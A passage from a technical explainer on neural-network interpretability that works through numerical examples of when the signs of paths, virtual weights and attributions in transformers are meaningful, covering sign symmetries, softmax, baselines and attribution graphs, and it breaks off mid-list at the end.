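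As an example, consider a linear network with one input x, two hidden units and one output. The incoming weights are W₁ = (1, −2) and the outgoing weights are W₂ = (3, 1), so

y = (3·1)x + (1·(−2))x = 3x − 2x = x

The path through the first unit is +3, the path through the second is −2, and the total is 1. Several changes to the weights leave y = x intact:

| Change | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Paths | Total |
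|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, −2 | 3, 1 | +3, −2 | 1 |
| Flip the second unit | 1, 2 | 3, −1 | +3, −2 | 1 |
| Double the first unit | 2, −2 | 1.5, 1 | +3, −2 | 1 |
| Swap the units | −2, 1 | 1, 3 | −2, +3 | 1 |
| Mix the units | −1, −2 | 3, −2 | −3, +4 | 1 |

Flips and rescaling do not change either path, and swapping the units only changes the order of the paths. Mixing, in the last row, is an exception, which the next part covers.

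The signs of the complete paths also preserve everything about the weights' signs that flips cannot change. Suppose two networks have the same layout, no zero weights and the same sign on every complete path. Call a weight "changed" if its sign differs between the two. Every complete path contains an even number of changed weights. For a given hidden unit, the number of changed weights is therefore either odd on every route from the inputs or even on every route, because all these routes can continue to the output along the same weights. Flipping the units with odd numbers in one network makes all its weights' signs match the other's, so the signs differed only by flips.

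The counting argument extends to products that don't run between two fixed ends, as long as each sign-free unit appears an even number of times. This helps when comparing two rank-one matrices, such as two of the subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues extract. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) measures the overlap of two such matrices by multiplying the similarity of their writing vectors, the similarity of their reading vectors, and the sizes of the matrices. If the two similarities are −0.8 and −0.9, their product is +0.72, so the subcomponents do much the same thing, although the writing vectors alone would suggest that they do opposite things. Flipping both vectors of one subcomponent would make both similarities positive and leave the product unchanged.

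### When units can mix

The last row of the table shows the result of inserting M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and its inverse between the two layers. The first hidden unit becomes the sum of the original two. The paths are now −3 and +4, so both have changed sign. The second unit still computes −2x, but the path through it now raises the output instead of lowering it.

Other choices of M can give the two paths any values that add up to 1. For example, incoming weights of (1, 1) and outgoing weights of (100, −99) give paths of +100 and −99 and compute the same function. In this network, the function determines only the total, so the way the total divides between the two units is arbitrary in sign as well as size.

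Whether single paths are meaningful depends on whether the architecture lets units mix. Tanh units can't mix, and ReLU units can only in a few special cases.

One can mix the internal coordinates of an attention head's values, typically 64 or 128 of them, without changing the head's output, as long as W_O undoes the mixing. Flipping the sign of coordinate 17 never changes the sign of a path from a token through that coordinate to a logit, but mixing coordinate 17 with coordinate 18 can. Neither operation changes the sum over all the head's coordinates, which the matrix product W_O·W_V computes. The same is true of the product of queries and keys. With rotary position embedding, coordinates can mix only within their own plane, so the contribution of a single plane to an attention score is also meaningful.

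### Tanh and other smooth activations

With an activation function σ between the layers, the output is no longer a sum of weight products times inputs, but by the chain rule its slope with respect to an input is still a sum over paths. Each path contributes the product of its weights, multiplied by the slope σ′(z) at every unit it passes through.

Flipping a tanh unit replaces z by −z. The slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(z), is the same at z and −z, so the extra factor doesn't change. (The slope of any odd function has this symmetry.) The factor is also always positive, so a path's contribution to the slope has the same sign on every input, and only its size varies.

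With tanh units, the example becomes

y = 3·tanh(x) + tanh(−2x)

At x = 0 both slopes are 1, and the paths contribute +3 and −2 as before. At x = 1 the slopes are 0.42 and 0.07, so the paths contribute +1.26 and −0.14. The second unit is close to its limit there, so small changes in x hardly affect it. The logistic sigmoid behaves the same way, since its slope is also positive and even.

As Oskin (2026) notes in *Through the Looking Glass*, GELU has a minimum near z = −0.75 and rises on both sides, so its slope is negative to the left of that point. In the example at x = 1, the second unit has z = −2, where GELU's slope is about −0.085. The product of the weights along its path is −2, but the path contributes (−2)·(−0.085) = +0.17, so a small increase in x raises the output along this path. For GELU and SiLU units, the sign of a path therefore depends on the slope at the current input as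 well as the weights.

### Sums over paths in ReLU networks

ReLU allows an exact sum over paths for the output itself, because a ReLU unit in effect multiplies its input by 1 or by 0. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) writes the output of a network without biases as

y(x) = Σₚ xₚ · Aₚ(x) · vₚ

Here xₚ is the input where path p starts, and vₚ is the product of the weights along it. Aₚ(x) is 1 if every hidden unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise. *G-SGD* (2018) uses the path value vₚ and the activation status Aₚ(x) to train ReLU networks in a form that positive rescaling of the units doesn't affect.

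vₚ is positive if the path contains an even number of negative weights and negative if the number is odd. A bias works like a weight on a constant input of 1, so it starts a path partway through the network. *Playing the network backward* (2026) shows that these shorter paths follow the same rule. They count as complete because the constant 1 can't change sign.

With ReLU units, the example network computes

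y = 3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−2x)

If x is positive, only the first path is on and y = 3x. If x is negative, only the second is on and y = −2x. The paths' total of 1 therefore no longer describes the network for either sign of x, so we have to check which paths are on before adding them up.

The example also shows that a negative path can make a positive contribution. At x = −1 the second path contributes (−1)·(−2) = +2. Its minus sign means that raising x lowers y while the path is on. When inputs are never negative, a path and its contribution have the same sign. This is the case for tokens, which are either present or absent.

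Ivan and Florian (2020), in *Training highly effective connectivities within neural networks*, wrote out this sum for a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each, which has eight paths to each output. If all the weights in a layer have the same size, every path has the same size, and the paths differ only in their signs and in when they are on. They suggested that training could then work by changing signs alone, so that some paths cancel others. To test this, they fixed the sizes of the weights at their starting values and trained only the signs. A small network reached 98.1% accuracy on handwritten digits this way, against 98.0% with ordinary training. ResNet-18, a larger network, reached 87.9% on a harder task, against 90.5% with ordinary training. Evidently a network can learn most of what it normally learns through changes in sign alone, although the experiment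 can't show which individual paths matter.

### Paths through a transformer

In a language model, the natural endpoints for paths are tokens and logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows how to write a simplified transformer as a sum of paths from tokens to logits. Its models contain only attention layers, and its equations omit biases and normalisation.

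The embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector in the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into logits. In a model with no layers in between, the logits are W_U·W_E applied to the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this the direct path. Because it depends only on the current token, it can at most capture which tokens tend to follow which. For example, the entry of W_U·W_E for "Barack" followed by "Obama" may be large and positive. Every transformer has a direct path, because the residual stream carries the embedding to the output.

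An attention layer adds one more term for each head h. Write tᵢ for the token at position i and Aʰᵢⱼ for the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. The logit of token c at position i is then

logit(c) = (W_U·W_E)[c, tᵢ] + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ · (W_U·W_OVʰ·W_E)[c, tⱼ]

where W_OV = W_O·W_V. The matrix W_U·W_OV·W_E contains the OV paths. Its entry for c and tⱼ is the amount that the head adds to the logit of c if it gives all its attention to tⱼ. Attention shares are never negative, so the entry's sign is also the sign of the contribution.

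The shares come from attention scores, which have paths of their own:

score(i, j) = (W_Eᵀ·W_QK·W_E)[tᵢ, tⱼ]

where W_QK = W_Qᵀ·W_K. (This leaves out position information and a constant scaling factor.) A QK path starts at the attending token, runs to the head and goes back down to the token that might receive attention. Since both ends are tokens, flips inside the model cannot change the sign of its entries. Mixing can't change them either, because these matrix products add up everything that passes through the intermediate coordinates. The same applies to the direct and OV paths.

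A different input token changes a head's attention scores as well as what the head sends through the OV path, so the OV path alone does not determine how the output changes. Elhage and colleagues separate these two effects by running the model once, recording the attention shares and treating them as constants. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens, and the formula above gives each token's exact contribution.

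"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that most heads in its one-layer models were devoted largely to copying. The OV entry from a token to its own logit was usually positive, so attending to a token made that token more likely to come next. The OV entries also revealed a kind of error. One head raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" by attending to "keep" from both "in" and "at", with OV paths from "keep" that raised both "mind" and "bay". Because the sign of an OV path doesn't depend on which token is attending, the head also raised the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

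Expanding the product of two attention layers gives four kinds of terms, just as (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab. They are the direct path, the first layer's heads, the second layer's heads, and pairs of heads in which the second copies what the first wrote. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its paths are the entries of W_U·W_OV²·W_OV¹·W_E, where the superscripts number the layers. The signs of the two heads' separate OV paths do not determine the signs of this product's entries, so one has to compute the product.

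First-layer heads can also change where second-layer heads attend. An induction head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. It can do this because a first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position. The relevant path to the attention score is W_Eᵀ·W_QK²·W_OV¹·W_E, which again has a token at each end. If the entry linking a token to itself is positive, the induction head attends more to positions just after an earlier copy of the current token.

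### Which ends have fixed signs

Many interesting paths begin or end inside the model, and their signs are meaningful if the unit at that end has a fixed orientation, as hidden units in a ReLU or GELU layer and transcoder features do. The entries of W_in·W_E, where W_in holds the layer's incoming weights, show which tokens directly raise or lower the unit's pre-activation. The entries of W_U·W_out, where W_out holds the outgoing weights, show which logits the unit directly raises or lowers when its activation is positive.

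Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, listed all such paths for a one-layer transformer, using a transcoder in place of its layer of hidden units. The paths fall into six families. Writing W_enc and W_dec for the transcoder's incoming and outgoing weights, the products are:

| From | To | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Logit | W_U·W_E |
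| Attended token | Logit | W_U·W_OV·W_E |
| Feature | Logit | W_U·W_dec |
| Token | Feature | W_enc·W_E |
| Attended token | Feature | W_enc·W_OV·W_E |
| Pair of tokens | Attention score | W_Eᵀ·W_QK·W_E |

Positions in the text count as extra tokens here, because the model adds a vector for each position to the residual stream. Every entry in these products is a virtual weight, and no flip can change its sign.

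Residual-stream coordinates, queries, keys, values, tanh units and singular vectors don't qualify as endpoints, because their signs are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues say that part of a model has a "privileged basis" if the architecture encourages features to line up with individual coordinates. This distinction helps show where units can mix, but it does not settle whether their signs are arbitrary. For example, a tanh unit can flip sign even though tanh units can't mix.

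In a gated layer, the gate has a fixed orientation but the up and down vectors can flip together. A path that passes through both is safe. For a SwiGLU unit, the direct contribution of token t to the logit of c is

SiLU(g·x) · (W_U·d)[c] · (u·W_E)[t]

The last two factors change sign together, so their product keeps its sign. The gate's factor is positive when g·x is positive and slightly negative otherwise. So one can ask whether a unit promotes "Paris" when it reads "France". Oskin found that in models with gated layers, nearly half of the components that carried a prediction had a negative activation, so reading their outgoing vectors without that sign gave the wrong tokens.

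### Softmax makes signs relative

Although the logits can't be flipped, adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A change to the weights can do this. Zhao and colleagues note that adding one vector to every row of the matrix before a softmax doesn't change the softmax's output. If that matrix is W_U, all the paths from a given token to the logits change by the same amount. A path of −1 could become +2, provided that the paths from the same token to every other logit also rise by 3. Knowing that a path lowers a logit is therefore not enough to tell how it affects the model's predictions, which depends on whether it lowers that logit more than the others.

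Suppose that three tokens, A, B and C, have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and a component then adds −1, −3 and −2 to these logits. All three contributions are negative.

| Token | Logit before | Contribution | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| B | 1 | −3 | −2 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The component lowers A's logit but raises its probability from 0.67 to 0.91, because it lowers the other two logits by more.

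Taking the difference between two logits removes the problem. The component adds −1 − (−3) = +2 to the difference between A and B, which multiplies the odds of A against B by e², regardless of how it affects C. Researchers often use differences when a task has two natural answers. For example, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) studied how the language model Gemma 2B chooses between two forms of a verb by attributing the difference between their logits to the model's components. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) did the same for a model that sorts elliptic curves into two classes.

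If there is no obvious alternative, one can subtract the average contribution across all tokens. In the example the average is −2, so the centred contributions are +1, −1 and 0. Oskin does this by subtracting the average row of W_U from the token's row.

However, a centred value compares a token with the whole vocabulary, including tokens that have almost no chance of appearing. It also does not always match the change in probability. C's centred contribution is 0, but its probability falls by about half. For small contributions aᵢ, the change in the logarithm of a token's probability is approximately

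aᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ·aⱼ

where pⱼ is the current probability of token j. The average in this formula gives more weight to likely tokens. In the example it is about −1.58, mostly because A is already likely, so C's contribution of −2 is below average. It is best, then, to use a difference for claims about two particular tokens, centred values for listing what a component promotes in general, and the weighted average for its effect on one prediction.

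Centring also matters for summaries of whole matrices. Elhage and colleagues use the eigenvalues of W_U·W_OV·W_E to detect copying. An eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of tokens that the head maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue suggests that a group of tokens promotes itself. Flipping the eigenvector's sign doesn't change the eigenvalue, but shifting all the logits equally can. With two tokens, the matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]] has eigenvalues 1 and 1. Subtracting 3 from every entry gives the same predictions but eigenvalues of 1 and −5. Subtracting each column's average before computing the eigenvalues removes this ambiguity. Elhage and colleagues separately warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits.

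The attention softmax has the same property. Adding a constant to all the scores of one attending token leaves its attention shares unchanged, so a negative QK entry doesn't mean the head avoids a token. Entries for the same attending token can be compared, but Elhage and colleagues point out that entries for different attending tokens can't be, and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them.

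The effect of an attention score on a logit depends on a second comparison, because raising one score takes attention away from the other tokens. Suppose a head divides its attention 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among three tokens whose OV paths to some logit are 1, 2 and 6. The head adds 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.3 to the logit. Raising the second token's score by 1 lowers this to about 2.2, even though that token's OV path is positive, because 2 is below the head's average of 2.3. Turner and colleagues derive the general rule that changing one attention score changes the head's output in proportion to the difference between what that token would contribute and what the head contributes on average.

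### Practical limits

The number of paths grows very quickly with depth. In a fully connected network, the number of paths between one input and one output is the product of the hidden layers' widths, so three hidden layers of 1,000 units give a billion. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 single heads, 9,504 pairs that could act as virtual heads and 380,160 triples. Routes that pass through at most one head per layer number 13¹², or about 23 trillion, even without counting the layers of hidden units. Each route is also a large matrix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix of OV paths for a single head has 2.5 billion entries.

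Matrix multiplication adds up the linear paths without listing them, so one can often compute the total for a given pair of endpoints. Elhage and colleagues also describe a way to test whether longer paths matter. They record a model's attention shares, then run it again with those shares held fixed. In this run, they save each head's output but keep it out of the residual stream, which leaves only the direct path. In the next run, they add the saved outputs where the heads would normally write, which adds the paths through one head. Repeating this adds paths through two heads, then three, and the change in prediction error at each step measures how much the added paths contribute. In their two-layer model, virtual heads made little difference, though they expected these might matter more in larger models.

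Normalisation causes a different difficulty, because LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide the residual stream by a positive number that depends on the input. This can't change the sign of a single path, but it can change the balance between paths that go through different normalisation steps. Suppose the +3 and −2 paths in the running example go through different steps, and on some input the first is scaled by a half. The total goes from 3 − 2 = 1 to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. A total computed from the weights alone could therefore have the wrong sign on that input, so it should be computed with the scales the model actually applies. Turner and colleagues avoided the issue by training their model without normalisation, so that each path is a fixed product of matrices.

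Even when every sign is right, a single path may be a poor guide to the total, because large contributions often cancel. Oskin split the centred logit of the predicted token into contributions from individual hidden units and from the coordinates of attention heads. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total, which means those in its favour added up to about eight times the net total. In the study's main model, the opposing contributions were about twenty times the net total.

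This makes it hard to say how many components are responsible for a prediction. Measured against the total size of all contributions, the answer was between 3,000 and 200,000 components. Measured against the net total, 53 components accounted for 90% of a typical prediction in the main model. The second figure depends on choosing to treat most of the opposing contributions as background. Oskin supports it with an experiment that kept eight components and set all others at that position to zero. The model still produced the same token, whereas eight random components never did so in 115 tests. The counts also depend partly on an arbitrary choice of attention coordinates, because mixing the coordinates would change their separate contributions without changing the model's function. Counting each head as a whole would avoid this problem.

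Turner and colleagues found a particularly close case of cancellation. One transcoder feature in their model was active on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, which suggested that it tracked position. Position information also reached the feature through attention. When one of these two inputs rose by 1, the other fell by about 0.99, so their sum was roughly constant. The sum never exceeded about 30% of the input required to activate the feature.

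## Reading signs in attributions and attribution graphs

An attribution combines a slope with the value that a unit takes on a particular input, so its sign depends on both. Suppose a hidden unit h affects an output through y = −2h, and h is −3 on some input. Gradient times activation, the usual method, gives

(−2)·(−3) = +6

The weight is negative, so raising h would lower y, but the attribution is positive because it compares the actual value of h with zero. The output would be 0 at h = 0, and it is 6 at h = −3. With a ReLU unit, a non-zero attribution always has the same sign as the slope.

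### Baselines

The value that an attribution compares with is its baseline. For a linear effect with weight w, actual value h and baseline h₀, the attribution is

w·(h − h₀)

Gradient times activation uses a baseline of zero. If h averages −5 across the data and we use that average as the baseline instead, the attribution becomes (−2)·(−3 + 5) = −4. The unit now counts against y because its value of −3 is higher than usual, and higher values lower y. Both attributions are correct, but the +6 is measured against a network that lacks the unit, and the −4 is measured against a typical input.

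An input's zero point can be an arbitrary feature of its measurement scale, and moving it can flip the sign of the attribution. Suppose a model computes y = 2C from a temperature C in degrees Celsius. At −5 °C, gradient times input gives −10. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 23 and the same model is y ≈ 1.11F − 35.6, so the attribution is about +25.6. The output is −10 either way, but gradient times input leaves out the constant −35.6 in the Fahrenheit version.

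Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, makes the baseline explicit. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies this average by the distance moved. For a function with one input, the result is always f(x) − f(x₀). With several inputs, the separate attributions add up to that difference. Take f(x) = (x − 2)² at x = 3, where the function equals 1 and its slope is 2:

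| Method | Calculation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2·3 | +6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 − 4 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 2 | 1 − 0 | +1 |

Gradient times input gets the comparison with zero wrong because it extends the slope at x = 3 down to zero, while the function rises again as x decreases below 2. Integrated gradients gets the comparison right, but its sign still depends on the baseline, because f(3) is lower than f(0) and higher than f(2).

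When a sign-free unit flips, its baseline h₀ must flip too, so that the attribution becomes (−w)·(−h + h₀), which equals the original w·(h − h₀). A baseline of zero meets this requirement. So does an average over the data or the unit's value on another prompt, as long as it is remeasured in the flipped network. The requirement rules out a fixed number such as −1, which one might choose because it is the lower limit of tanh.

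Sigmoid units are an exception even with a baseline of zero, because flipping one replaces its output h with 1 − h. If h = 0.7 and the outgoing weight is 2, the attribution is +1.4. After the flip, the output is 0.3 and the weight is −2, so the attribution is −0.6. The attributions differ because an output of zero after the flip corresponds to an output of 1 before it, so the two baselines represent different states of the unit.

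### Edges between sign-free components

An attribution graph represents a network's computation on one input. Its nodes are parts of the network, and its edges are attributions from one part to another. In the graphs of Bushnaq and colleagues, the nodes are subcomponents, and the edge from a source c′ to a target c is

attr(c′→c) = (∂a_c/∂a_c′)* · a_c′ · g_c′

Here a_c is the activation of subcomponent c, calculated by multiplying its reading vector V by the layer's input. The asterisk means the calculation blocks gradients at every other subcomponent, so the slope measures only the direct effect. The last factor, g, is how much the source matters on this input, judged by whether one can ablate it without changing the output. Flips don't affect g, because they leave the subcomponent's matrix unchanged.

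Flipping the source's sign changes the sign of both its activation and the slope, so the edge stays the same. Flipping the target's sign changes only the sign of the slope, so the edge changes sign too. The sign of an edge into an interior sign-free component is therefore not meaningful, but the sign of an edge into a logit is, because a logit cannot flip.

On "The princess lost", for example, the two largest positive edges into the logit of "her" come from a subcomponent of the last attention layer and one in the preceding layer of hidden units. Flipping the orientation of either subcomponent leaves these edges positive. The attention subcomponent's own largest incoming edges come from a key and a value subcomponent at "princess", so these two matter most to it. The signs of its incoming edges depend on its orientation, so flipping it would turn a list of its top positive inputs into a list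 of its top negative inputs. Two edges into the same target can still be compared, because flipping the target reverses both signs.

Multiplying the edge by the target's activation also removes the ambiguity, because the activation changes sign along with the slope. A positive result means that the source pushes the target further in the direction it has already taken. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) defines edges that include both the source's and the target's activations in this way.

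### Multiplying edges along a path

The signs of edges can be misleading when one follows a path through several of them. Suppose that a₀ feeds a₁, and a₁ feeds a₂, which is a logit difference. On some input a₀ = 2, the slope of a₁ with respect to a₀ is −1.5, and the slope of a₂ with respect to a₁ is −2. If everything is linear and there are no other inputs, then a₁ = −3 and a₂ = 6. With g = 1 throughout, the edges are

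a₀→a₁: (−1.5)·2 = −3

a₁→a₂: (−2)·(−3) = +6

Setting a₀ to zero takes a₂ from 6 to 0, so the effect of the path from a₀ through a₁ to a₂ is +6. Multiplying the path's two edges, −3 and +6, gives −18, which wrongly suggests that a₀ lowers a₂. The product is wrong because it contains an extra factor of a₁, which is −3. Dividing the first edge by a₁ removes that factor. This gives −3/−3 = 1, meaning that a₀ supplies all of a₁, and 1 × 6 = +6.

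If a₁ flips, the product of the edges changes sign, but the corrected value does not:

| | Original | After a₁ flips |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −3 | +3 |
| Slope from a₀ to a₁ | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Slope from a₁ to a₂ | −2 | +2 |
| First edge | −3 | +3 |
| Second edge | +6 | +6 |
| Product of the edges | −18 | +18 |
| First edge divided by a₁, times second edge | +6 | +6 |

On a longer path, every edge that ends at an interior component needs the same division. It's simpler to multiply the slopes along the path and then multiply once by the first activation, which here gives (−2)·(−1.5)·2 = 6. This also works when an interior activation is zero and division is impossible.

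UNPACK, a method from *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), uses a similar division. It starts with the contributions to a logit and passes credit for them backwards through the model. At each step it gives input i the share rᵢ/Σⱼrⱼ of the credit, where rⱼ is the signed contribution of input j.

These shares can become very large when contributions cancel. If a unit receives +10 and −9, its total is 1 and the shares are +10 and −9, so each input gets about ten times the unit's own credit, with opposite signs. Over many steps, a few paths can get scores far larger than the logit. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the magnitude of the denominator at or above 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions. In this example, the denominator rises from 1 to 15.2, and the shares become +0.66 and −0.59. The shares keep their signs but add up to only 0.07, so most of the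 unit's credit is lost.

In a network with nonlinear steps, the slopes are accurate only near the current input. Bushnaq and colleagues warn about this, using the attention softmax as an example. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 4.6 above the second's, so it gets 99% of the attention. The slope of its share with respect to its score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and multiplying by 4.6 gives an attribution of about 0.05. But removing the 4.6 would lower the share by 0.49, to a half. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which introduced the predecessor of Bushnaq and colleagues' method, describes gradient-based attributions as often poor approximations of causal importance.

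### Negative edges between non-negative features

Edge signs are easier to interpret if the nodes have fixed orientations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built graphs of this kind for an 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's layers of hidden units with transcoder features, which can write to several later layers. These features use JumpReLU, an activation function that returns zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged.

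The method also holds attention shares constant, as Elhage and colleagues did, and fixes normalisation scales, so that features affect each other linearly. The edge from feature s to feature t is a_s·w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the virtual weight from s to t, including any routes through attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. Since a_s is positive for any active feature, the edge has the same sign as w. A negative edge therefore means that s inhibits t, so removing s with attention held fixed would raise t's pre-activation by the size of the edge.

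Two negative edges in a row mean release from inhibition. Suppose feature A inhibits B, and B inhibits C:

B = ReLU(5 − A)

C = ReLU(10 − 2B)

If A = 2, then B = 3 and C = 4. The edges are −2 from A to B and −6 from B to C. Without A, B would rise to 5 and C would fall to 0, so A raises C by 4. Multiplying the edges gives +12, and dividing that by B's activation of 3 gives the correct +4. Without the division, the product has the right sign, because B cannot be negative, but the wrong size.

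Inhibition that succeeds completely disappears from the graph. If A = 6, B is 0 and C is 10. A graph of active features leaves B out, so it has no path from A to C, even though removing A would turn B on and reduce C to 0. Ameisen and colleagues found a real case in which features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not normally include the suppressed features. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

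In another example, the model had to complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Features related to basketball had positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. Only differences between logits matter, so neither sign alone would show that the features favour "basketball" over "football", but the two together do.

### Influence scores and cancellation

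A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers need a way to choose which parts to keep. Ameisen and colleagues use an influence score for this. They replace every edge with its absolute value, or set negative edges to zero, and then divide the edges into each node by their sum. If A is the resulting matrix, then

B = A + A² + A³ + …

adds up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes. The score therefore measures how strongly one node is connected to another, but not in which direction it pushes. If a feature reaches a logit by two routes that contribute +3 and −3, its net effect is zero, but with absolute values its influence is as large as if both routes were positive. Setting negative edges to zero instead would remove inhibition from the score altogether.

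Pruning a graph by this score can even change the sign of a total. Suppose the edges into a logit are +45, −35 and twenty edges of −1, for a total of −10. Keeping the largest edges until they cover 80% of the total absolute value leaves +45 and −35, which add up to +10. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the logits. Computing signed totals from the full graph and using the pruned graph only to decide what to look at avoids such errors.

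Cancellation can also hide suppression behind a positive attribution. Chen and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 small, using prompts like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Alice". According to earlier work by Kevin Wang and four co-authors (2023), the second "Bob" triggers a mechanism that suppresses "Bob" as the answer. This would suggest a negative attribution from the second "Bob" to the logit of "Bob" minus the logit of "Alice".

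UNPACK gave the repeated name +7.3% of the total positive credit, and two other methods that allow negative scores gave it +2.1% and +26.2%. These attributions are probably positive because the model also tends to copy names it has seen. Chen and colleagues estimated the size of this copying effect from prompts with three different names, which have no repetition to suppress. There, the name in the same position received +23.9% for predicting itself and +8.7% for predicting an unrelated name. Compared with the 23.9% baseline, UNPACK's 7.3% is a sign of suppression, even though it is still positive. In models of the Pythia family, the same attribution was negative at three of five sizes.

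### Inhibition that moves attention

Treating attention as constant hides some inhibition. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens. With all the attention, the first token would add 4 to a logit difference and the second would add nothing, so the head adds 2. A feature then raises the second token's score by 2.2, which changes the shares to 0.1 and 0.9, and the head now adds only 0.4. The feature also has a direct edge of +1 to the logit difference, so its net effect through the two paths is −0.6, but a graph that treats attention as constant shows only the +1.

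A graph that treats the shares of 0.1 and 0.9 as constants contains only the +1. The feature's full effect is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the graph has the wrong sign. Testing the edge won't reveal the error if the experiment also keeps attention fixed, as the experiments in "Circuit Tracing" do. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) lists several other methods that trace circuits of features and treat attention as a constant.

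Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give an example in which the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to cover this. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained networks that write a vector as a sum of a few features, to split the residual stream at both the attending and the attended token. An attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and errors. The contribution of a pair is

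a_q · a_k · (v_qᵀ·W_QK·v_k)

where q and k are the features at the attending and attended tokens, the a's are their activations and the v's their directions. Reversing a feature's direction and activation together leaves this unchanged, so its sign is meaningful. A negative contribution lowers the score of the attended token, though not necessarily its share of the attention.

Kamath and colleagues used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku checks simple statements. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They found one group of heads, which they call concordance heads, that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and a group of discordance heads that does so when they don't. Banana–yellow pairs contributed positively to the concordance heads' scores and negatively to the discordance heads' scores. The signs were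 reversed for banana–red pairs.

They then tested these signs by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads on the "yellow" prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". All three changes were in the direction the signs predicted. The same heads also seemed to distinguish correct from incorrect sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23.

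Some inhibition is still easy to miss, because the method explains attention scores rather than attention shares, and because Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out important negative contributions and look for them by hand. Unlike in the graphs in "Circuit Tracing", effects through the layers of hidden units in their graphs are not linear and may hold only near the current prompt.

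Other approaches also try to explain where heads attend. The edges of Bushnaq and colleagues include the effects of key subcomponents on attention, but with the limits of local slopes. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts and attribute high scores to features that align within them.

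### How well attributions agree with interventions

The published correlations between attributions and interventions are fairly high, but most of them ignore signs. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence scores averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean that both sets of numbers have the same ranking. Since the influence scores are unsigned, the researchers used the absolute values of the changes. The result is evidence that the graphs identify the strong connections, but it would be the same if every edge had the wrong sign.

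Chen and colleagues used a different score, which measures the spread or size of a component's effect, so it has no sign either. They compared this score with the rise in prediction error after they cut the component off from later attention heads or later layers of hidden units. Within layers, the Spearman correlations were between 0.72 and 0.96 for models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

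In another experiment, which does take direction into account, "Circuit Tracing" made the same small change to the original model and to its transcoder-based replacement, with attention fixed in both, and compared how later activations changed. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the two resulting changes was roughly 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. It fell over later layers. Even at a similarity of 0.8, some signs can be wrong. For example, a predicted change of (3, 1) and an actual change of (3, −1) have a similarity of 0.8, but the second number has the wrong sign.

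The number of steps an intervention tests also matters. If attention is fixed, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge between two features, because it measures the same linear weights used to calculate the edge. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard the later, indirect effects as the real test. In one such test, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "36+59=" while the researchers reversed the activations of features for a number ending in 6. This reduced the activity of later features for the answer's last digit but mostly left those for its approximate size unchanged. The model answered 98 instead of 95.

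These interventions are often stronger than ablations. Setting an activation to the negative of its original value moves it twice as far as setting it to zero, and gives a transcoder feature a value it could not normally have. The researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Their experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

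### Reporting a signed edge

A claim that one part of a network promotes or inhibits another should include five things:

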